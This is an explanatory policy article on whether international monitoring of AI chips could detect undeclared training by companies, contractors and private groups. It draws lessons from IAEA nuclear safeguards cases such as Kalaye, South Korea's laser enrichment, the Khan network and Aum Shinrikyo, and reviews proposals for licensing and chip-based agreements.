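# Can international monitoring of AI computing detect training by companies, contractors and private groups?

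## What compute monitoring would check, and who the non-state actors are

Compute monitoring is a proposed way of tracking the hardware used to train powerful AI models, in order to check who is training them. Companies train these models on AI chips, specialised processors that fill large data centres. A monitoring body that knew where the chips were and what they were doing could tell a good deal about who was training which models. Researchers mostly describe such monitoring as part of an agreement between states, in which governments would promise to limit the training of the most powerful models, or to test them before release, and inspectors would check that they did.

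Companies own most AI computing hardware and rent much of it to one another, while states own rather little. A private group with enough money could in principle assemble its own. An agreement between governments would therefore depend partly on detecting training by companies and private groups that had not signed it.

### Why chips, and how to count them

A model is made from data, algorithms and computing. Inspectors can count the chips that do the computing, but not data or algorithms, which are files that anyone can copy. Chips leave the factory in known numbers and need power and cooling, and a large training run uses many of them for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published through the research organisation RAND, defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months, and limits its proposals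 to that scale to leave smaller users alone. The biggest installations are hard to overlook. Colossus, the xAI system that led the world in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of some 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. It is the product of four quantities:

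training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training compute of that year's most powerful models at roughly 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). If H100s ran at 40% of their peak, a figure chosen only for this example, that training would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for a month or 3,000 for a little over three months. Colossus would finish in a day and a half if it ran nothing else. Pilz and colleagues report that the biggest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer large for a frontier model.

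Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count is misleading. Summit, a US government machine that led the field in 2019, had nearly 28,000 AI chips, but their combined computing power equaled that of only about 3,500 H100s. Analysts therefore convert mixed sets of chips into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI hardware, notes that chips also differ in memory and software, and that the unit is most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit.

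A *cluster* is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Proposed agreements use two sorts of limit, and Wasil and colleagues build their list of violations around both. A *training threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, or may not carry it out at all. A *cluster threshold* is a size above which the owner must register a cluster and accept monitoring. The training threshold is closer to what the parties care about, but nobody can count operations from outside a building, and inspectors have a much better chance of finding a cluster. However, size alone does not determine how much training a cluster can do, so there is a case for using both thresholds. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s would also reach 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran for nine and a half months.

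### Declarations, and two ways they fail

A use of computing is *declared* if someone has reported it to the monitoring body as the rules require, and *undeclared* if not. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on declared uses and checks on undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors would confirm that the developer produced the model the way it claims, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules demand. For undeclared uses, they would confirm that all computing at known data centres is accounted for, and that "no actor" has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

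Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction, between *correctness* and *completeness*. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a company might declare a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that actually used 3 × 10²⁵. This is a failure of correctness, because the monitoring body has a record of the run but the figure is false. Another company might truthfully report every run at its two registered data centres while operating a third that it never registered. This is a failure of completeness. Checking the declared runs would not expose it, so inspectors would have to search for undeclared facilities.

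Private actors make complete declarations harder to obtain, because a government can report everything it knows and still submit an incomplete declaration if a company has withheld information from it.

### Who owns the computing

Pilz and colleagues gathered public data on some 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They counted only single-campus systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time, so their figures cover large clusters, not all AI chips. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership made up the rest.

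The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, but the shift is large and appears throughout the data. The most likely bias would understate the private share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

A newer estimate counts chips instead of sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a combined 71% of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data do not capture every owner, and Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other" customers, outside the big cloud companies, the leading AI developers and the Chinese buyers.

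Inspectors under an agreement between states would thus work mostly in company buildings. The metered chips would belong to companies, and the witnesses would be company employees. The logs would contain some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets, which is why Baker and colleagues emphasize protecting models, data and code from theft during inspection. Concentration makes monitoring easier, because a regime that reached just five companies would cover about 70% of the world's AI computing.

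The remainder is still very large in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 200,000, as much as the whole of Colossus in 2025. The month-long run with 10,000 H100s described above would need one chip in every 2,000, so monitoring that covers 99 per cent of chips can still miss a training run at the scale of the 2024 frontier.

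### Three actors, with and without their government's knowledge

Here, a *non-state actor* is a company, contractor or subnational group that is not an organ of a state. Whether its government knows what the actor is doing matters a great deal, because under most proposals the government would file the declaration and let the inspectors in.

The first case is a company that runs its own data centres, as Google and Meta do. If its government knows of an undeclared training run and keeps quiet, the state itself has broken the agreement, and inspectors should expect obstruction. If the government does not know, its declaration is wrong but made in good faith, and it has search powers, courts and a reason to use them once the monitor alerts it.

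"Contractor" covers two arrangements. In the first, a firm trains a model for a state, for instance for a defence ministry. The ministry knows about the training, but the office that compiles the government's declarations may not. In the second, a developer rents capacity in somebody else's data centre. Renting is normal for leading AI developers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five big companies for their computing. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was unusual in owning most of the computing it used.

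Rented computing can involve three governments: the host country's, the owner's and the tenant's. Any of them may know about a training run while the others do not. Governments have begun to treat renting as a separate problem from ownership. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its curbs on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. These curbs are export controls and give no one a right of inspection.

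A *subnational group* is an organised group inside a country that acts without its government's authority, such as a criminal network or an armed movement. Most of these groups cannot afford to buy 10,000 chips, which come to $350 million at Colossus's price of about $35,000 per chip. More of them can afford to rent, since a tenant pays only for the time it uses. A government may know of such a group and tolerate it, or be too weak to stop it, and either way it may prefer not to tell an international body. If the government does not know about the group, no one with a duty to report will have information to pass on.

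Much of the writing on verification focuses on governments as suspects. Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods partly by whether the suspected nation has to grant access. That is the right question when the government is the violator or its accomplice. When a company has deceived its own government, the government may readily consent to inspections, and the obstacle is that neither it nor the inspectors know where to look.

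### Five situations a monitor must cover

The same actor may train a model in its own building, in a rented one or abroad, and the monitor starts with different information in each case.

| Situation | What the monitoring body already has on file | What it still has to establish | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | The site, its owner and its chips | Whether the declared jobs add up to all the computing the site could have done (*compute accounting*) | The owner, and the host government for access |
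| Rented capacity | The site and its owner, but perhaps not the tenant or the purpose | Who is running the job, and whether several rentals serve a single run | The cloud company, and often a second government |
| A hidden site | Nothing about the site; perhaps records of chips that have gone missing | That the site exists and holds a large cluster | Insiders, intelligence agencies, chip sellers |
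| Chips scattered over many sites | Possibly nothing, if each site falls below the cluster threshold | That the sites are training one model together | Chip sellers, network operators, many small owners |
| A site in a country outside the agreement | Nothing that the host country has any duty to provide | That the site exists, and whether a company from a member state is using it | Member governments with influence over the company or its suppliers |

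In the first two situations, the monitor knows where the site is but not what happens there. When a site is hidden, the monitor doesn't know its location either. *Chip tracking*, which means recording where AI chips are and who holds them from the factory onward, might help find it.

The scattered case depends on *decentralised training*, in which a developer trains one model on chips at many sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Developers have trained models across more than one site before. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly each used several AI supercomputers, according to Pilz and colleagues. But those were a handful of very large installations belonging to well-known companies, so the examples don't show that hundreds of small ones would work as well.

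The last row is more a legal problem than a detection problem. Satellites can photograph a data centre in any country, but inspectors have no right to enter one in a country that never joined the agreement.

### Where international talks stand

No binding international agreement on monitoring AI computing appears to exist. Talks between the United States and China had produced none by early December 2026. Together, the two countries hosted about 90% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

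The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later they announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The passages from both statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits but do not mention chips, thresholds or inspection.

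The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Donald Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi Jinping but gave no details of their content or timing. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Press reports do not make clear whether the two sides also held a formal session of the dialogue in November.

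Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it possible that the two countries would set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but thought comprehensive governance unlikely. One of them, the China analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two could agree on which incidents to share.

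## How nuclear safeguards cover private actors, and what they missed

Nuclear inspection has followed the sequence Triolo describes since the 1970s, with companies reporting to their own government before governments report to one another. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear watchdog, check that nobody diverted civilian uranium or plutonium to bombs. These checks, called *safeguards*, have applied to private companies from the start.

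### Uranium counts, whoever owns it

A state without nuclear weapons signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium in most forms) in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". This applies regardless of ownership, so a private fuel plant is covered on the same terms as a ministry's reactor. Older agreements had covered only specified facilities or materials, and the IAEA described the newer template to its General Conference as a shift towards the full fuel cycle.

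Companies do not sign safeguards agreements. Their government sets up a national accounting system, and operators measure the nuclear material they receive, produce, ship and lose. The government must report any change in stocks to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. It must also report without delay if it believes that more than an agreed amount may have gone missing. IAEA inspectors check the government's findings with their own measurements.

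For each plant, or section of a plant, the accounts come down to a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − closing stock as measured

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. Its books should show 1,020 kg. If the stocktaking finds 1,017 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly, so the IAEA reports the gap with its limits of accuracy and has to judge whether it is due to measurement error or diversion.

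Inspectors do not have to show who took the material or why, because the stated aim of safeguards includes detecting diversion "for purposes unknown". This helps when a company is dishonest, because its own government may know no more than the inspectors do.

Safeguards cover more than inspectors can see on routine visits, which are limited to the records and certain "strategic points" that the IAEA and the government have agreed on in advance. To see more, inspectors need a special inspection, and they must consult the government first. If the evidence points to a company, the IAEA still deals with the state. The IAEA's board can call on the government to act and can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine or prosecute an operator.

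Safeguards also do not apply to mining or ore processing. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (counted by a formula that gives less weight to lower enrichment). A state can also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, and the IAEA then has no right to classified information about that use. A similar military exclusion in an AI agreement would exempt a contractor who trains a model for a defence ministry from monitoring.

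### How much material, and how fast

Safeguards aim at "timely detection" of the diversion of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these values, along with estimates of how long it would take to turn each material into metal bomb parts. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in uranium, and enrichment raises its share.

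| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

How often inspectors check a material depends on its conversion time, so they must check plutonium metal much more often than natural uranium. They also plan for two patterns of theft, abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period.

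Some experts consider the quantities too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* cites an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for cutting them by a factor of about eight. The values would then be about 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

The safeguards are designed around violations by governments. The glossary defines an "acquisition path" as a series of steps that a state could follow, and the conversion times are for a government that already has working plants and tested procedures. A private group would almost certainly need longer, so the figures are conservative for such a group, provided that inspectors know about the material.

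### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it declared under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA had been checking whether declarations were correct but had few means of checking whether they were complete, the same distinction drawn earlier for AI. It responded with the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540. States choose whether to conclude an *Additional Protocol* based on this model.

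A state with a protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material, and its duties are the same whether a facility is publicly or privately owned. It describes every building on each nuclear site and gives the location of its uranium mines. It declares the scale of work at each place that does any of 15 kinds of manufacturing or construction, including assembling gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. It also reports exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them.

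A laboratory can research enrichment for years before any uranium enters the building. For research at this stage, the protocol distinguishes between state-backed and private work.

| | Research that the state funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions | Research in which the state has no such part |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The state must declare it | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to declare it |
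| Subjects | Seven, from uranium conversion and enrichment to reactors and reprocessing | Enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | Inside the state |
| Access for inspectors | Yes, or an effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means | The same |

Neither column covers theoretical or basic research. The drafters presumably chose the weaker wording because a government knows what it pays for but may have no law requiring private laboratories to report experiments that don't use uranium. As a result, a government that searches in good faith but misses such a laboratory has not broken the protocol, even though its declaration is incomplete.

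An AI agreement that copied this distinction would put most frontier training under the weaker duty, since companies fund and run it themselves. Drafters could avoid that by covering chips regardless of who owns them, as INFCIRC/153 does with uranium. Or governments could license large training runs, which would arguably make them "specifically authorized" and so subject to the firm duty.

The protocol also widened inspectors' access. They can go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also choose locations elsewhere in the country to collect air, soil or dust, although a government that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to meet the request. Companies can ask their government to arrange "managed access", which protects commercial secrets while letting inspectors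 resolve the question they came to investigate. But the IAEA is not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything in a declaration, so it uses much of the new information to find inconsistencies.

When a state has both agreements and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This is the strongest assurance the agency gives about a whole country, but it is based on finding no signs of a violation, so it cannot rule out a small laboratory that left none.

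### Limited coverage in the nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept these inspections. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this one-sided arrangement in 1967, according to the US State Department. Their objections led to a separate US agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980. All five nuclear powers now have voluntary agreements with the agency. Under an Additional Protocol, each also chooses the measures it considers useful.

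Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports much narrower findings for the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, where the IAEA vouched only for material in "selected facilities" to which it had applied safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular items and sites.

Inspectors have decades of experience with the whole nuclear industry in countries like Japan, but far less in the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to cover.

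### Theft and terrorism come under other rules

If a criminal gang steals plutonium, the accounts may reveal the loss, but the state must guard the store and catch the thieves. Separate instruments set out those duties. The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* refers to "the unlawful taking and use of nuclear material", and the convention requires its members to protect material during international transport and make its theft a crime. An amendment in force since 2016 also requires them to protect material and facilities inside their own countries.

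UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member. It requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain controls on exports and borders. The council defined a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That definition covers a company that trades illegally as well as a terrorist cell, but not a company working within its licence.

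Neither instrument created a body of inspectors. A committee of the Security Council reviews what governments report about their own laws, so a state can pass every law the resolution requires and still fail to detect smuggling. Safeguards provide independent measurements, but almost entirely in places where someone has declared nuclear material.

### Kalaye Electric: a company that belonged to the state

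In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited the following February, around the time Iran acknowledged its centrifuge programme (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2003).

Inspectors became interested in a Tehran workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, a subsidiary of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but denied that anyone had used nuclear material there and claimed that its engineers had tested their designs only by simulation. The denial mattered legally because Iran had to declare any test with uranium gas. Its safeguards agreement did not require it to declare a factory for centrifuge parts, as the IAEA (2003) acknowledged that June.

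In May, ElBaradei repeated a request to take samples at the workshop. The IAEA had also proposed sending experts to assess how the programme could have come so far without using nuclear material. Iran did not allow the sampling until August, and by then workers had substantially altered the premises. The IAEA nevertheless reported that the samples contained particles of high and low enriched uranium that did not match the material Iran had declared.

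In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The state had known about the tests all along, and had previously blamed leaking cylinders for the disappearance of some of the gas. The admission came about four years after the first test.

The particles had shown that Iran's earlier account was false, but they did not prove that anyone had made bomb-grade uranium in the workshop. Iran attributed the highly enriched particles to contaminated equipment from abroad, and in 2005 the IAEA judged that the evidence tended to support this for most of them.

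Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, and the IAEA used the protocol's wider access at Kalaye the next month (IAEA 2004). Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, according to the UK government.

### South Korea: the institute and its ministry

In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium. The institute is a government body, but South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and the Korean institute told its supervising ministry about the uranium only in late June 2004.

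South Korea's government informed the IAEA of the experiments on 23 August, in connection with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The protocol had entered into force on 19 February (IAEA, 2004) and allows 180 days for that declaration, so the disclosure came within a week of the deadline. Preparing the declaration probably brought the experiments to the ministry's attention. The uranium should have appeared in the country's ordinary accounts four years earlier.

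Some people disputed that the scientists had acted alone. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* cites a senior diplomat who claimed that the institute's president had authorised the uranium experiments and had known of separate work with plutonium. South Korea had also turned inspectors away several times in earlier years, according to an IAEA document reported by the Los Angeles Times (2004). These refusals do not prove that ministers knew about the experiments, but they weaken the claim that the government was taken wholly by surprise.

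The quantities were tiny. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* reports about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to an average of around 10% over ten experiments, and 0.7 grams of plutonium. The uranium contained less than a three-millionth of a significant quantity of uranium-235, and the plutonium was about one part in 11,000 of a significant quantity of plutonium. But some of the uranium was enriched to 77%, and ElBaradei called the failure to report "a matter of serious concern", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research*. A system designed to detect the loss of kilograms was unlikely to detect such a test by measurement, so it depended on the institute being honest with its ministry.

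### The Khan network: suppliers in many countries

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. From about 1987, he and a network of engineers and traders in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Gulf sold centrifuge technology, first to Iran and later to Libya and North Korea. Some suppliers knew what they were selling, but a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Libya said it had not known their purpose.

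American and British intelligence agencies did more than inspectors to uncover the trade. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, some sixteen years after the first sales, and claimed he had acted without official permission. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government denied any part in the sales. It never let IAEA inspectors question him directly, and many outside analysts doubt that such a senior official could have shipped equipment for so long without help from others in the state.

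Safeguards gave the IAEA little power over Khan's network. Pakistan was outside the NPT, and Malaysia had no Additional Protocol, which would have required it to report exports of centrifuge equipment. Even with a protocol, a government can report only the exports it knows about, and the network used false end users and companies that each handled only a few components. Resolution 1540, adopted less than three months after Khan's confession, was partly a response to this gap.

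### Aum Shinrikyo: a sect that wanted uranium

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious sect with trained scientists. In 1993 it bought Banjawarn, a remote sheep station in Western Australia. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee later found that the sect had been interested in mining uranium there. No public evidence suggests that it produced a useful amount. Its members tested the nerve gas sarin on sheep, and the sect sold the property in 1994.

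Australian authorities had one early warning, in September 1993, when customs officers found dangerous chemicals in the sect's luggage. A court fined two members, but officials did not connect the chemicals with a weapons programme. Australian police examined the station only after the sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, about two years after the purchase. Nothing indicates that either Australia or Japan had known of the search for uranium.

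Australia's comprehensive safeguards agreement did not cover ore in the ground, and the Additional Protocol did not yet exist. Technical difficulty was a more effective obstacle than the law, because one significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, and the sect would then have had to enrich it, which almost no private group can do.

### Which tool caught what

| Case | First sign | What provided confirmation | Time before exposure | Duty to declare at the time |
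|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye workshop | An opposition group's disclosures about Iran's programme | Environmental samples, then Iran's admission | About 4 years from the first uranium test | For tests with uranium, but not for making parts |
| South Korean institute | The government's own disclosure, with its first Additional Protocol declaration | IAEA inspections | About 4 years | Yes |
| Khan network | Intelligence work | Seized cargo and Libya's disclosures | About 16 years from the first sales to Iran | Very little, because Pakistan was outside the NPT and Malaysia had no protocol |
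| Aum Shinrikyo's search for uranium | A police investigation after the subway attack | Police and Senate investigators | About 2 years | None for ore in the ground |

Material accounting did not give the first warning in any of these cases. Because the cases are all known failures, they cannot show how often accounting has deterred a diversion. They suggest that IAEA tools work best on organisations close to a government. Inspectors could press Iran for samples because Iran was bound by an agreement, and South Korea's new declaration gave the ministry a reason to question its own institute. The IAEA had no comparable leverage over Khan's traders or the sect. Other institutions exposed both, but they exposed the sect only after people had died.

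### What carries over from uranium to chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) pairs 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and assesses how feasible each tool is technically, institutionally, politically and in the time available. It leaves aside whether the world needs an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea critics often dismiss as politically unworkable.

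She discusses three of the tools in detail. A public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments rates high, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports from developers rate medium. An itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low, because no existing international body could demand one.

The ranking measures how easy each tool would be to start, not how well it would catch a company hiding a training run. The database resembles one the IAEA already uses, which gathers open-source material twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard. It would help only if somebody had published a clue, as the Iranian opposition group did. A company hiding a training run would also leave it out of a voluntary report. The inventory is much closer to INFCIRC/153 and would give inspectors a number to check. This is why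 Krawec's other recommendation, to compare information from several independent streams, matters more than any single tool.

Chips are in some ways easier to measure than uranium. They are separate objects, so counting them avoids the uncertainty of weighing powder in a pipe. But a count shows only what the chips could do. A stocktaking in June will show that 8 kg of plutonium removed from a store in March is missing, but it won't reveal that a company used its chips for an undeclared run in March, because the chips will all still be in their racks. Compute accounting therefore needs records of use over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that existing rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that companies report themselves.

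The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest on physical traces, because those left by AI training don't last. Uranium particles at Kalaye survived for years and through a refurbishment. A data centre gives off heat and draws a lot of power while it runs, and Ansari reports that infrared imaging can pick up undeclared sites. But power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. The heat disappears once the run ends, and the owner can then move the model and delete the logs. Investigators who arrived four years late, as they did in Iran and South Korea, would probably depend on an employee or on records that someone outside the company had kept.

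Seals are one nuclear practice that does have a counterpart in AI monitoring. IAEA seals show that someone has opened a container, though they do not stop a determined operator from opening it. Ansari argues for the same standard in AI hardware, with devices that reveal interference but need not be impossible to defeat. That seems a sensible target, but he says that meters built into the chip, which such a system would need for firm evidence, still require research and development.

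Nuclear inspectors also benefit from the small number of places that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is chip manufacturing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, identify chip fabrication, distribution and user access as the points where controls could apply. Fabrication is the most concentrated today, though Ansari expects that concentration to decline. The comparison is weaker once chips are sold, because buyers use the same chips for ordinary business as for frontier training, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Regulators would also have to keep revising a training threshold, while a significant quantity of nuclear material is based on physics that does not change. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given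 capability.

Finally, chips don't need a step like uranium enrichment before they can be used. Aum Shinrikyo could buy land with uranium under it and still be years from a weapon, but a group that obtains enough working chips can start training once it has power, cooling and software. Inspectors then have only the length of the run to detect it. Monthly visits might catch the month-long run on 10,000 H100s described earlier, but they would usually miss the same training on a machine the size of Colossus, which would finish sooner.

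## The view that states should answer for their companies

Nuclear inspectors deal with governments, which deal with the companies on their territory. Several proposals for AI follow the same arrangement. States would agree on limits, each would license and inspect its own companies, and an international body would check how well each state did this.

The best argument for making states answer for their companies is that only governments have the powers that monitoring requires. A government can search a building, make a cloud company hand over its records and prosecute someone who lies to an inspector. The IAEA can do none of these things, even after half a century of inspections. National law also binds companies without their consent, so when a state joins an agreement, it covers every company on the state's territory, including those founded later. If one of them trains a model in secret,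 other governments know to hold that state responsible.

Relying on national regulators would also make trade secrets less likely to leave the country. An international inspector who studies a developer's methods closely enough to judge their safety could take that knowledge abroad. Trager, Harack and colleagues therefore propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that national agencies act as a "firewall", examining companies themselves and sharing little with the international body.

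There are also few companies to regulate, at least at the frontier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He adds that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

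### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave individual companies to national regulators. Similar bodies already audit how governments regulate aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force evaluates national controls on money laundering.

The organisation and national regulators would first agree on minimum standards. Each state would then write them into law, including three kinds of licence:

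- A developer would need a licence for any model above a training threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the data and hardware before training began.
- A company that trains models on a large scale would need a licence for itself, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- A data centre above a cluster threshold, for example 1,000 chips, would need a licence too. Its operator would have to account for every chip it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

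The organisation would audit both the laws and the state's ability to enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Punishment would then be automatic unless governments acted to stop it, whereas sanctions normally fail because nobody acts to start them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one large market left.

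They find the record of similar bodies encouraging. FATF reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much money laundering this prevented. The figures suggest that outside pressure changes national rules, but they are little evidence of whether regulators catch private offenders, which is what matters with a hidden training run.

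Some states that host data centres will have no specialist regulator. The organisation could monitor companies for them, while their governments kept the power to punish. This would help a government that was willing to act but lacked expertise, but not one that tolerated what a company was doing, because it would not ask for the service.

The scheme covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Military contractors would therefore be exempt. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect military agreements to take longer and see civilian rules as practice for them.

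The example thresholds could also let illegal training go unreported. On the assumptions used earlier (H100s running at 40% of their peak), 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A data centre with 900 chips would take only three days longer, and its operator would not need a licence. The developer would still be breaking the law, but nobody at the data centre would have a duty to report it. Regulators could fix this by lowering the cluster threshold or raising the training threshold.

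### An agency backed by access to chips

Belfield also starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, protect their models from theft, report their data-centre use and share the results of safety tests. Later, regulators could require approval before training. If a company refused, the government could prevent it from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

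An International AI Agency would then grow out of the national regulators in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test new models.
2. The institutes share their methods and results.
3. Governments use international summits to turn the methods into common standards.
4. The agency monitors whether companies and states meet them.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections at the largest data centres.

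Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. This agency would inspect companies and data centres itself, unlike the organisation Trager and colleagues propose, though Belfield considers the difference one of degree. He also treats inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement.

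The agency's power over governments would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would begin by registering advanced chips and auditing who held them, then require security features in new ones. Eventually they would refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks stockpiling would offer little protection, because chips go out of date within a few years at most.

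Losing access to chips is a serious threat to a government or a large company, which needs new ones every year, but it matters much less to a private group that already has enough for the one training run it wants to do.

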